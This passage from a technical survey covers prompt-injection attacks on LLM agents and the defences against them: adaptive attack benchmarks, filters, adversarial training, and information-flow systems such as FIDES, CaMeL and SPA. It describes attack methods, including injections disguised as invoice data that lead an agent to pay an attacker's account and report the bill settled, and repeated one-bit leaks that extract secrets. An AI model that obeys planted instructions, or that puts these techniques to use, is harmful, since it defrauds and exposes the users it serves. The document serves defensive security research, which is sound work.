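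Government testers got a similar result without the model's parameters or much time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. The testers targeted the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks using some of the Workspace tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the software a company runs.

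CAISI also repeated attacks 25 times for each of five goals. The average attack success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost 100%, so some goals evidently remained hard however often the testers tried.

About a year later, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger public contest. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single success is weak evidence that a model is easy to attack. Resistance varied widely between models and did not simply follow capability. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models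 often worked on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap, less resistant model and then tries them on a more resistant one will therefore tend to underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

### An attacker with a small budget

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much that would cost. Such attacks may still be practical against something like a company's travel assistant, because the successful searches were often short. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 attempts. *SecPO* puts the price of a full search, with 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases, at under $200 using cheaper attacking models.

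*AutoDojo* tests the objection more directly, because its attacker gets very little information. It is not told which defence the agent runs, and it has no access to the model's parameters or the agent's reasoning. It receives only the number of times each candidate injection succeeded. The attacker gets six rounds for each combination of goal and place to plant text. In each round, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes one new injection. The software then tries this injection on every user task in which the agent reads the planted text. The banking environment has 16 user tasks, so six rounds there can require up to 96 runs of the agent.

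The tests covered ten defences and five main target models, with six task environments, three from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn (where only two of the models took part). These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Type | Benign utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
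| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The three filters that had performed well against the fixed attack all did worse against the adaptive one. The attack success rate (ASR) against PIGuard was already 26.0% with only two rounds, compared with 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. Showing the attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure lowered the ASR to 23.4%, apparently because the attacking model then focused on getting past the filter and wrote text that no longer persuaded the agent.

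Progent, by contrast, withstood the adaptive attacks. A language model derives a policy from the user's request, and a separate rule-based check uses that policy to allow or block each tool call. Rewording the injection does not change the policy. CaMeL and ROPE, which check where the contents of a tool call came from, also withstood the attacks. DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent runs, and its ASR more than doubled, though from a low base.

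CaMeL did not reduce attack success to zero in every case. With GPT-5.4-mini, the fixed and adaptive attacks each succeeded in 5.0% of the travel cases. It seems more likely that the policy permits the attacker's action than that clever wording got past the defence. The protection also reduces utility, as the table shows for CaMeL. Progent lost only a few points on AgentDojo, but with it both models completed fewer than 7% of the user's tasks on AgentDyn, which are open-ended.

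A few rounds of attack are enough to expose a weak filter on an older model, but they achieve much less against stronger models. The ASR against Claude Haiku 4.5 never rose above 1.8%, with or without a defence, and the ASR against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard rose from zero to 8.2%. The company's objection therefore has some force for these models, provided that its likely attackers really are limited to a few rounds. For this reason, an "adaptive ASR" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

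The budget also assumes that the attacker can practise on the agent. This is easy with a publicly available assistant, since anyone can open an account and send themselves hostile emails. It is harder with an agent that a company built for internal use, but attacks developed in one environment or on one model can work on others, which reduces the difficulty.

### Requests that leave the action open

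Whether an injection succeeds also depends on what the user asked for. *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks into three classes. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request. A param-open request names the action but leaves some details to outside content, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An action-open request leaves even the action to outside content, as in Costa and colleagues' to-do list example.

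With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of param-open cases and 54.2% of action-open cases. Success rates rose in the same order without any defence or adaptation, at 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%. This is probably because an agent with an open-ended request looks for something to act on, and the attacker can supply it as ordinary data. In one bill-payment case, PIGuard deleted the fixed injection because it read like a command. The adaptive version looked like part of the bill and gave the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard recognised none of it as an instruction, and the agent paid that account and reported the bill settled.

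Progent showed no such gradient, with 3.1%, 10.1% and 8.3% for the same three classes. On many action-open tasks, it limits the agent to read-only tools, so the agent can't make a payment that an injection requests. The same restriction may also prevent the agent from completing the user's to-do list.

The evidence for the top class is thin. Its 24 cases come from only four user tasks, and three of those are in the Slack environment, where the fixed attack succeeded most often anyway. AgentDyn has twelve action-open tasks, and its attack success rates don't rise steadily as requests become less specific. With no defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded in 23.6% of fully specified cases, 65.5% of param-open cases and 52.6% of action-open cases. In AgentDyn's daily-life environment, the class made little difference. Precise requests are probably harder to attack, but it is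 less certain whether leaving the whole action open is worse than leaving out a detail.

A vendor's attack success rate (ASR) depends on the mix of requests in the test. An assistant whose users mostly write open-ended requests like "deal with my inbox" is more exposed than a score from precisely worded tasks suggests, especially if its main protection is a filter.

### What a failed attack establishes

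Let *r*(*a*) be the ASR that attacker *a* achieves against a defended agent, and let *R* be the highest ASR that any attacker within the threat model could achieve. A test measures *r*(*a*) for one attacker, and *r*(*a*) ≤ *R* by definition, so the result is only a lower bound on *R*. Apart from sampling error, a measured rate of 28% shows that *R* is at least 28%, but a measured rate of zero doesn't narrow the range for *R*, because no rate can be below zero.

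Testing a defence with attacks can thus refute the claim that it holds against a class of attackers, but cannot prove it. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". This also applies to adaptive tests, which usually produce a higher attack success rate than fixed ones, but still give only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

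DataFilter shows how loose that bound can be. *AutoDojo* compares its own attack with four earlier adaptive methods, each with the same number of runs against GPT-4o-mini. Against DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time, less than the plain fixed attack at 12.6%, while the new attack succeeded 33.4% of the time. A vendor who had tried only the four earlier methods could have truthfully reported that DataFilter stopped 94% of adaptive attacks.

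The figures in the table above are also lower bounds for more specific reasons. The attacker had to submit newly written text even where an existing injection worked better, which is why the adaptive column is sometimes below the fixed one. A real attacker would use whichever worked. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker practised against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test. In every case, the search varied only the wording, while the benchmark fixed the goal. Rewording is the natural way to adapt to a filter, but a sensible attacker facing a monitor would look for a harmful action that the policy allows, which this search did not cover.

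To refute a defence's claims, an attack must also have actually succeeded. Automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring, so Nasr and colleagues checked the recorded successes by hand. *SecPO* reports 67 false alarms among 1,024 inspected outputs from a benchmark that detects success by looking for a particular word. Often, the word had appeared inside a longer one.

A failed search is still some evidence that an agent resists prompt injection, and it is stronger evidence when the same search, with the same budget, has broken other agents on the same tasks. An attacker who fails against every agent may just be a poor attacker. But inferring that other attackers will fail still requires a judgement about how good this one was, and the confidence intervals in the previous section do not account for uncertainty in that judgement.

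### Image classifiers and training on strong attacks

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the same problem a decade ago. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Researchers reported that many defences were highly robust against fixed attacks of this kind, but *AutoDojo* recounts that Athalye and colleagues broke them in 2018 by adapting the attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose designers had already run their own adaptive tests.

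Defences are harder to test for language models than they were for image models. Automated attacks on image models took little compute and worked far better than human attempts, so a defender could run a strong test overnight. Skilled people still beat automated attacks on text, so an automated score is more likely to understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

For image models, adversarial training did produce lasting robustness, at least against the kinds of attack it covered. This method generates new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training and trains the model on them. Training on a fixed collection of attacks had failed, as it later did for Meta-SecAlign. *SecPO* applies adversarial training to prompt injection and is the best evidence so far that a trained defence can improve under adaptive testing.

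Each training example has a clean input *x*_clean, a version *x*_inj with an injection added, a good response *y*_w that answers the user, and a bad response *y*_l that obeys the injection. Training adjusts the model π_θ to prefer the good response, but keeps it near the original model π_0 so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. Meta-SecAlign's method measures this nearness on the injected input, where the original model often obeys the attacker, so the training partly preserves the behaviour it is supposed to remove. The new method measures it on the clean input instead. It minimises

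−log σ( β log [π_θ(*y*_w | *x*_inj) / π_0(*y*_w | *x*_clean)] − β log [π_θ(*y*_l | *x*_inj) / π_0(*y*_l | *x*_clean)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. Putting *x*_inj in place of *x*_clean gives the older method. The ideal behind the change is a model that responds to a poisoned email exactly as the original model would have responded to the same email without the poison.

The developers generated the attacks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each example, an attacking model made 240 attempts against the current version of the small model, and the developers trained on the best one. They then reused the stored injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The AgentDojo search in the table repeats the one by Nasr and colleagues, with 800 attempts per case.

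| Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo benign utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDojo ASR, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo ASR, adaptive search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTap ASR, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

The two kinds of training perform almost equally well against the fixed attack and differ clearly only against the search. With the new training, three adaptive attacks on SEP, another benchmark, which tests the model without tools, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 13.3%. Both changes to the training lowered the search's ASR on SEP, from 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign's training to 60.9% after adding the stronger attacks and 13.3% after also changing the formula. Successful attacks on AgentDojo cost $34.90 each on average, up from $5.92 without the new training.

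These results weaken the view that training can never help against an attacker who adapts. The same search had broken the original model in four out of five cases, so its failure here is some evidence that the training helped. The evidence is stronger because Sitawarin, who ran the search in the study by Nasr and colleagues, is one of the developers.

The 8.8% rate comes from seven successes in 80 cases, and even if the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 17%. No contest has pitted human attackers against the model, and people had succeeded where the earlier search failed. The AgentDojo figures also come from tests that used sandwiching as an extra defence. In DTap, injections close to the user's task succeeded in 12.3% of 481 cases, compared with 7.6% overall. Gong and colleagues had already found this kind of injection effective.

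Comparisons with commercial models are even less precise. *SecPO* lists DTap attack success rates of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but each model ran in different agent software, and the DTap attacks are fixed.

The training also assumes that the application correctly labels which text is untrusted, and it teaches the model to ignore instructions in that text. Handling the to-do list requires a model to follow such instructions only when they fit the user's request, and the developers regard getting a model to do this as an open problem. The attacks that still succeeded tended to present the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTap attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

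## Enforcing information-flow rules outside the model

The injections that still succeeded against the best-trained model presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Software outside the model can block such an action without assessing how plausible the text is, provided the text's origin has been recorded. Information-flow control labels data by origin, carries the labels through each step, and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a sandbox controls only whether the agent can reach some data, not how the agent uses it afterwards. Information-flow control also restricts that later use.

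FIDES, an agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, applies information-flow control to the ordinary agent loop. It has both a formal guarantee and AgentDojo scores, so readers can directly compare the two kinds of evidence.

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES labels each piece of data for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label is U (untrusted) if an attacker could have written the data and T (trusted) otherwise. The simplest confidentiality labels are L (public) and H (secret). A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data, so an email's label might name its sender and recipients.

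Labels have an order. The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result takes the *join* of their labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example:

- T ⊔ U = U, because a text with one untrusted ingredient may contain an injection.
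- L ⊔ H = H, because a text with one secret ingredient may reveal the secret.
- {Ann, Bob, Cy} ⊔ {Bob, Cy, Dee} = {Bob, Cy}, because only Bob and Cy may read both sources.

FIDES joins the two kinds of label separately, so (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H). Neither (T, H), a trusted secret, nor (U, L), an untrusted public web page, is more restrictive than the other, because they call for different precautions. An ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join is roughly what mathematicians call a lattice.

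Information is harder to track through a language model than through an ordinary program, because the model mixes all its inputs and it is hard to tell which input words shaped which output words. FIDES therefore labels everything the model writes with the join of the labels of everything the model has read. This is safe but coarse, because one untrusted sentence makes the whole response untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention a finer method that finds the messages that influence a response and regenerates it from those alone, but FIDES does not use it.

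Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with a policy. Two policies do most of the work:

- *Trusted action* allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted.
- *Permitted flow* allows a call that sends data only if everyone who would receive the data may read it.

The permitted-flow policy alone keeps data among people allowed to see it, but it does not prevent prompt injection, since a hostile email could still cause the agent to send a message. The trusted-action policy alone lets a user deliberately release confidential data, because only a trusted context can trigger the release.

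### The email assistant, step by step

In the earlier example, a user wants to send her manager a summary of her project emails, and an outsider's email contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox. Suppose first the assistant has labels and policies but otherwise runs the plain agent loop.

| Step | Label of the context | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request enters the history | Trusted, public | None needed |
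| The model requests a call that reads the mailbox | Trusted, public | Allow, since reading is not consequential |
| The application appends the emails to the history | Untrusted, readable only by the user | None needed |
| The model follows the hostile instruction and requests a call that forwards the top message to the outsider | Untrusted, readable only by the user | Refuse |

At the third step, the context combines a colleague's email, whose readers are {user, colleague}, with the hostile email, whose readers are {user, outsider}, so only the user may read the combination. The forwarding call inherits this label and fails both policies, because the decision came from an untrusted context and the outsider may not read the data. Rewording the hostile email doesn't change its label, which depends on where the email came from.

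The monitor also blocks the call that the user wanted. If the model ignores the hostile email and requests a call that sends an accurate summary to the manager, that call has the same label as the forwarding call, so the monitor refuses it, as it would even if the outsider's email were harmless. Plain labelling therefore stops the attack by blocking nearly everything the assistant might do after reading the mail.

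### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES recovers many of these tasks by hiding untrusted text from the planner model. When part of a tool result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable, shows the planner only the variable's name, and leaves the rest of the result visible. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the software substitutes the contents just before the call.

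Writing a summary requires a model to read the emails, so FIDES adds a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but has no tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The email task now takes three calls:

1. The planner reads the mailbox. The emails go into a variable labelled untrusted, and the context stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
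3. The planner sends the second variable to the manager.

The monitor allows the third call because the planner chose the action and the recipient in a trusted context, and only the message body is untrusted. The manager is not among the emails' permitted readers, but the mail policy treats a release from a trusted context as the user's own choice. The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty.

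The planner may also read a variable's contents itself. This makes the context untrusted, and the monitor then blocks the forwarding call as it did in the plain loop. A planner that uses variables badly therefore fails at more tasks but does not become easier to attack.

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data contained, and *data-dependent* otherwise. For example, a data-dependent task might be to check the last three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs information from the emails to choose its next call.

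A fixed output format limits how much untrusted information reaches the planner. For example, the planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is a meeting request, and the software forces the answer to be true or false. The planner reads only that answer. If it is true, the planner requests the meeting's details, which are stored in another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES can record the output format in the label, ranking Booleans below short lists of options, and short lists below free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted Boolean, but not an untrusted string, to influence a consequential call.

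One bit is too little to carry a new instruction, but an attacker can still choose its value. An outsider could get a meeting added to the calendar and choose its details. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested left out the fixed formats because most AgentDojo tasks do not need them, so the test results provide no evidence about policies that accept untrusted Booleans.

### What the labels guarantee

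Costa and colleagues show that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*, as well as safety properties. A safety property holds if a particular bad event never happens in the sequence of actions. A monitor can enforce it by recording past actions and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden sequence.

Explicit secrecy needs a little notation. Let *d* be the datastore, meaning everything the tools can read or write, and write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if two datastores agree on all their public parts. Suppose the agent starts from *d*₁ and makes a particular series of calls. Let *g* be the function that describes the combined effect of those calls on the datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that

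*g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂) for every *d*₂ with *d*₁ =_L *d*₂.

In words, if we hold the series of calls fixed and change only the secrets, nothing public changes. An email that contains a secret violates this, because a different secret would produce a different email.

Noninterference is stronger because the agent can choose different calls in each run. An observer of the public parts must still see the same thing whether the agent starts from *d*₁ or *d*₂.

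An example with two branches shows how these properties differ. Suppose a secret note records whether a merger is going ahead, and the agent has stored two public web pages, A and B, in variables. The agent emails page A to an outsider if the merger is going ahead and page B if it is not.

In a run where the merger is going ahead, the only outgoing call sends page A, so *g* is the function that puts page A in the outsider's inbox. If we apply the same *g* to a datastore in which the merger is off, the outsider still receives page A. The same reasoning works for the other branch, so explicit secrecy holds. But an actual run with the merger off sends page B, so an outsider who knows the rule learns the secret from the page, and noninterference fails. A leak through the choice between two calls is called an implicit flow.

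FIDES would catch a cruder version of this leak, in which the model reads the note and then types "yes". That word would inherit the note's secret label, and the permitted-flow policy would block it. But a stored page keeps its own public label, so the policy allows the call.

An attacker can repeat a one-bit leak to extract a longer secret. Suppose an agent answers every incoming email with one of two standard replies, and injections can make each choice depend on a different bit of a six-digit code. Twenty emails then reveal the whole code, because it has a million possible values and 2²⁰ is slightly more than that. The attack works only if the quarantined model sees the code along with the emails. Dongol formally confirmed this kind of leak for an agent that checks only the labels on data.

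Costa and colleagues accept the gap because noninterference would forbid almost any call with a public effect once the agent had read a secret. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant whose owner wants it to tell people who ask for a meeting when she is free. Noninterference would forbid this. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover what an observer might learn from timing or the length of network packets.

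The guarantee still covers the attack in the running example, where the outsider wants the contents of a message. But it assumes that someone has supplied correct labels.

### Theorems, enforcement and design arguments

Other systems enforce similar rules, but the claims made about them vary in strength. The table separates claims backed by a theorem, claims based on deterministic enforcement without a proof, and claims argued from the system's design.

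| System | Support for its claim | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| f-secure | Theorem | Untrusted results cannot return to the planner |
| FIDES | Theorem | Explicit flows of labelled data, and safety properties |
| Progent | Deterministic enforcement | Tool names and arguments |
| Invariant analyser | Deterministic enforcement | Sequences of actions |
| CaMeL | Argument by design | Where each value came from and who may receive it |

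f-secure, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, generates its plan from trusted data and leaves the execution to separate components that handle untrusted data. Its theorem states that untrusted results cannot compromise the plan. Costa and colleagues object that the practical version still lets implicit flows influence plans. Girrens and Wang identify another limit in *SPA* (2026), which is that f-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call. If the plan includes paying an invoice, the account number could come straight from the attacker.

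Progent's check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the policy from the user's request, so the claim covers enforcement and not the quality of the policy. The Invariant analyser (Balunović and colleagues, 2024) checks policies that Costa and colleagues treat as safety properties. FIDES could enforce these policies alongside its labels.

In CaMeL, a planner translates the user's request into code before any untrusted text arrives, and a quarantined model reads that text later. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks a policy for each tool. A stricter mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which is meant to close the two-branch leak. Dongol classifies CaMeL's security as argued by design rather than proved. Girrens and Wang point out that its guarantees depend on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

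A system with a formal proof can protect less than one without. CaMeL has no proof, but it can require that the account number in a payment come from a trusted source. f-secure may let an attacker's account number into the payment despite its theorem.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with AgentDojo's simulated tools and a fixed attack that names the tools the attacker needs. They ran GPT-4o with the policies off and on, and compared FIDES with the plain loop and with a planner that could store results in variables but never read them. The table gives the number of successful attacks AgentDojo recorded and, in brackets, the number that remained after the researchers reviewed them by hand.

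| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 160 (152) | 20 (0) |
| Variables only | 12 (0) | 14 (0) |
| FIDES | 23 (21) | 3 (0) |

With the policies off, FIDES did about as well as the tool filter, which allowed 20 attacks after review. Hiding text in variables helps, but the planner can still open a variable and obey the text inside. The zeros in the last column come from the policies, since even the plain loop reaches zero with them on.

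The review removed attacks from the count of successes for three reasons. In some cases, AgentDojo had wrongly counted an attack as successful because the agent requested a call that the monitor then refused. In others, the policy allowed the attacker's goal, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the text of an answer, for instance by making it recommend a particular hotel.

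In the second and third groups, unlike the scoring fault, the attacker got the intended result. Costa and colleagues exclude these attacks because they broke no rule. A company that would object to a planted hotel recommendation should count it as a successful attack and ask for a stricter policy, such as one that requires the text of answers to come from trusted sources.

The absence of successful attacks is little evidence for the theorem itself. The researchers assigned the integrity labels by marking as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo injection uses. Every injection therefore had the right label, and the theorem already covered it whatever its text contained. An attack could have succeeded only if the policy allowed the attacker's goal or the implementation had a bug, such as a tool wrapper that dropped a label. The test is useful for finding those faults, but several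 hundred passes add nothing to a claim about all possible texts. The test also could not reveal a field that someone had wrongly marked as trusted, because the labels came from the benchmark's own list of attacks.

Such a mistake might matter in a task where the user asks the agent to change her password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, and judged a large payment suspicious without opening the untrusted descriptions. The context stayed trusted, so the monitor allowed the change. In a real bank account, an outsider can choose the amount of a payment to the user, and so might influence the agent through a field labeled as trusted.

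### The cost in completed tasks

The benchmark is most clearly useful here for measuring utility. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments with equal weight for each.

| Planner and policy | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, policies off | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, policies off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, policies on | 50% | 61% |
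| Plain loop, policies on | 42% | 44% |

FIDES completes more tasks than plain labelling at the same level of protection, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early reasoning model. Most of the improvement with o1 comes from better use of variables. Switching from the plain loop to FIDES with the policies off lowered task completion by about 24 points with GPT-4o, but by only 6 with o1. Turning the policies on lowered it by a further 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. A better planner reduces the first drop, but it can't complete a task if every way of doing it breaks the policy.

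The banking environment shows this limit, since about 44% of its user tasks are data-dependent. Many of these ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the monitor then refuses the payment. The other 56% of tasks are data-independent, and FIDES with o1 completed 56% of all banking tasks. In Slack, 57% of tasks are data-independent, and FIDES with o1 completed 54% of all tasks. The completed tasks may include a few data-dependent ones that succeeded by luck, but the model seems to have little room to improve in either environment under the same policy.

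These completion rates had to be measured rather than proved, because the security guarantee holds for every model, including one that never finishes a task. Costa and colleagues can estimate a rough upper limit by reasoning about whether an ideal model would find a permitted way to complete a task, but GPT-4o may not find it. In one Slack task, GPT-4o listed all the channels even though the user had named the one she wanted. The list was untrusted, so after this unnecessary call the agent was no longer allowed to act.

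Measured utility can also be wrong. None of the travel tasks can be solved without reading untrusted text, yet the planner that could never read it completed 43% of them with GPT-4o, sometimes by guessing which hotel had the best reviews. With o1 and the policies off, the same planner completed only 2%. AgentDojo also gives agents credit for doing nothing when the information needed for a task is missing.

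### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons overstate the drawbacks of enforcement. A plain agent that completes 84% of tasks makes every payment without asking anyone for approval, which companies rarely allow. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. If a plain agent needs approval for every consequential call, a monitor that can show some calls are safe leaves the user with fewer to approve.

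They therefore measure the total number of approvals that an agent needs on the tasks it completes. They also measure completion with at most *k* approvals per task. If *v*(τ) is the number of calls in run τ that break the policy, this rate is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

With *k* = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on *k*, the user approves every call that the monitor would otherwise refuse. The plain loop has no labels, so every consequential call counts towards *v*(τ).

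With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, adding only labels to the plain loop reduced total approvals from 48.2 to 32.4 without changing the completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the policies. The tool descriptions mark which calls are consequential, and the planner must give a reason before opening a variable. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The table gives AgentDojo results averaged over five runs.

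| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain loop | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o4-mini | Plain loop | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Plain loop | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
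| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks without any approval than the plain agent completed with unlimited approvals. The plain agent's only protection was the user's attention, so the usual trade-off between security and utility largely disappears for this model on these tasks. With GPT-4o, however, knowing the policies made the agent worse than FIDES at working without approvals, so the method seems to need a model that can plan around the restrictions.

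The approval totals leave out failed tasks, so an agent that fails the tasks needing the most approvals will look more independent than it is. This probably explains part of FIDES's low total with GPT-4o. Planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 0.4 cents with plain labels, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia.

The more serious weakness is the reliance on user approval. Kolluri and colleagues treat the attack success rate on AgentDojo as zero by design because they assume that a user would notice and reject any harmful call. They acknowledge that people tire of approval prompts and accept them without reading, but leave the design of better prompts to later work. Endorsement makes each decision more consequential, because a user who overlooks one malicious line in a ten-item email and endorses the whole text turns off the trusted-action check for every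 action that derives from that text.

They did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Attacks diverted the plain agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But WASP pairs its attacks with only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Both are data-independent, so the planner never had to open a variable and the injections never reached it.

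### Agents that keep results between requests

Labels also have to stay attached to data in the agent's memory. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, the attack has no effect until Tuesday. An agent that stored the account number without its label would then treat the number as its own knowledge.

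The SPA system stores each result with its labels. When the user makes a new request, the planner sees a description of each stored result, such as "invoice details", but not the contents. The planner writes a complete plan in a small purpose-built language before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the whole plan. If any tool call would break the rules, SPA rejects the plan and does not ask for another, because repeated attempts could give hostile content a way to shape the plan.

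To deal with the two-branch leak, the checker also keeps a label for the current position in the plan, called the program-counter label. When a plan branches on a value, every step inside either branch takes the join of this label with the value's label. In the merger example, both emails would become secret because the choice between them depended on a secret note. SPA would then reject the plan because the outsider is not allowed to receive secrets. Girrens and Wang do not list a proof of the checker's soundness among their contributions, so their work offers deterministic enforcement but not a noninterference theorem.

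They tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each user task into two to five requests.

| Test | Label checks | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On AgentDojo, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced benign utility by 24 points. The checker rejected about 53% of all runs before execution, usually because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted arguments. The 0.2% in the last row is about two cases, and AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

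In this test, the label checks seem to add too little protection to justify their drawbacks, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. But the attack used works mainly by planting instructions in tool results, which the planner never sees. In a further run without label checks, the researchers showed later planners the stored contents in full, and attacks still succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so the test hardly covers delayed attacks. The false account number is dangerous even without an instruction, since a sound plan to pay the invoice will send the money to the attacker. Girrens and Wang leave attacks designed around such stored values to future work.

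## Machine-checked proofs against a worst-case model

The theorem for FIDES covers only explicit flows, so an attacker can still learn a secret from which call the agent makes. Noninterference would prevent this leak, but it would also prevent most useful work. Dongol takes a middle course with a framework called PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), which compares an agent with an injection-proof one, as mentioned in the first section. He proved or refuted the security of 25 small agents, most of them built to isolate one mechanism, and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL.

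The agents share one architecture. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan, which is a short program of tool calls and other steps. The model carries out the steps that need a language model, such as summarising an email, and its context is the untrusted content it has read so far. A runtime monitor allows or denies every tool call and every read of untrusted content.

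### The calendar assistant and the reference agent

Under noninterference, a calendar assistant can't tell people who ask for a meeting when its owner is free. The owner could write a policy that exempts the calendar, but she would need a new policy for every task. Such a policy also describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

It would also be too strict to call an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injection. Suppose an outsider's email instructs the model to send the owner's calendar, and the model does. The outsider learns when the owner is free, but an ordinary meeting request would have got the same answer.

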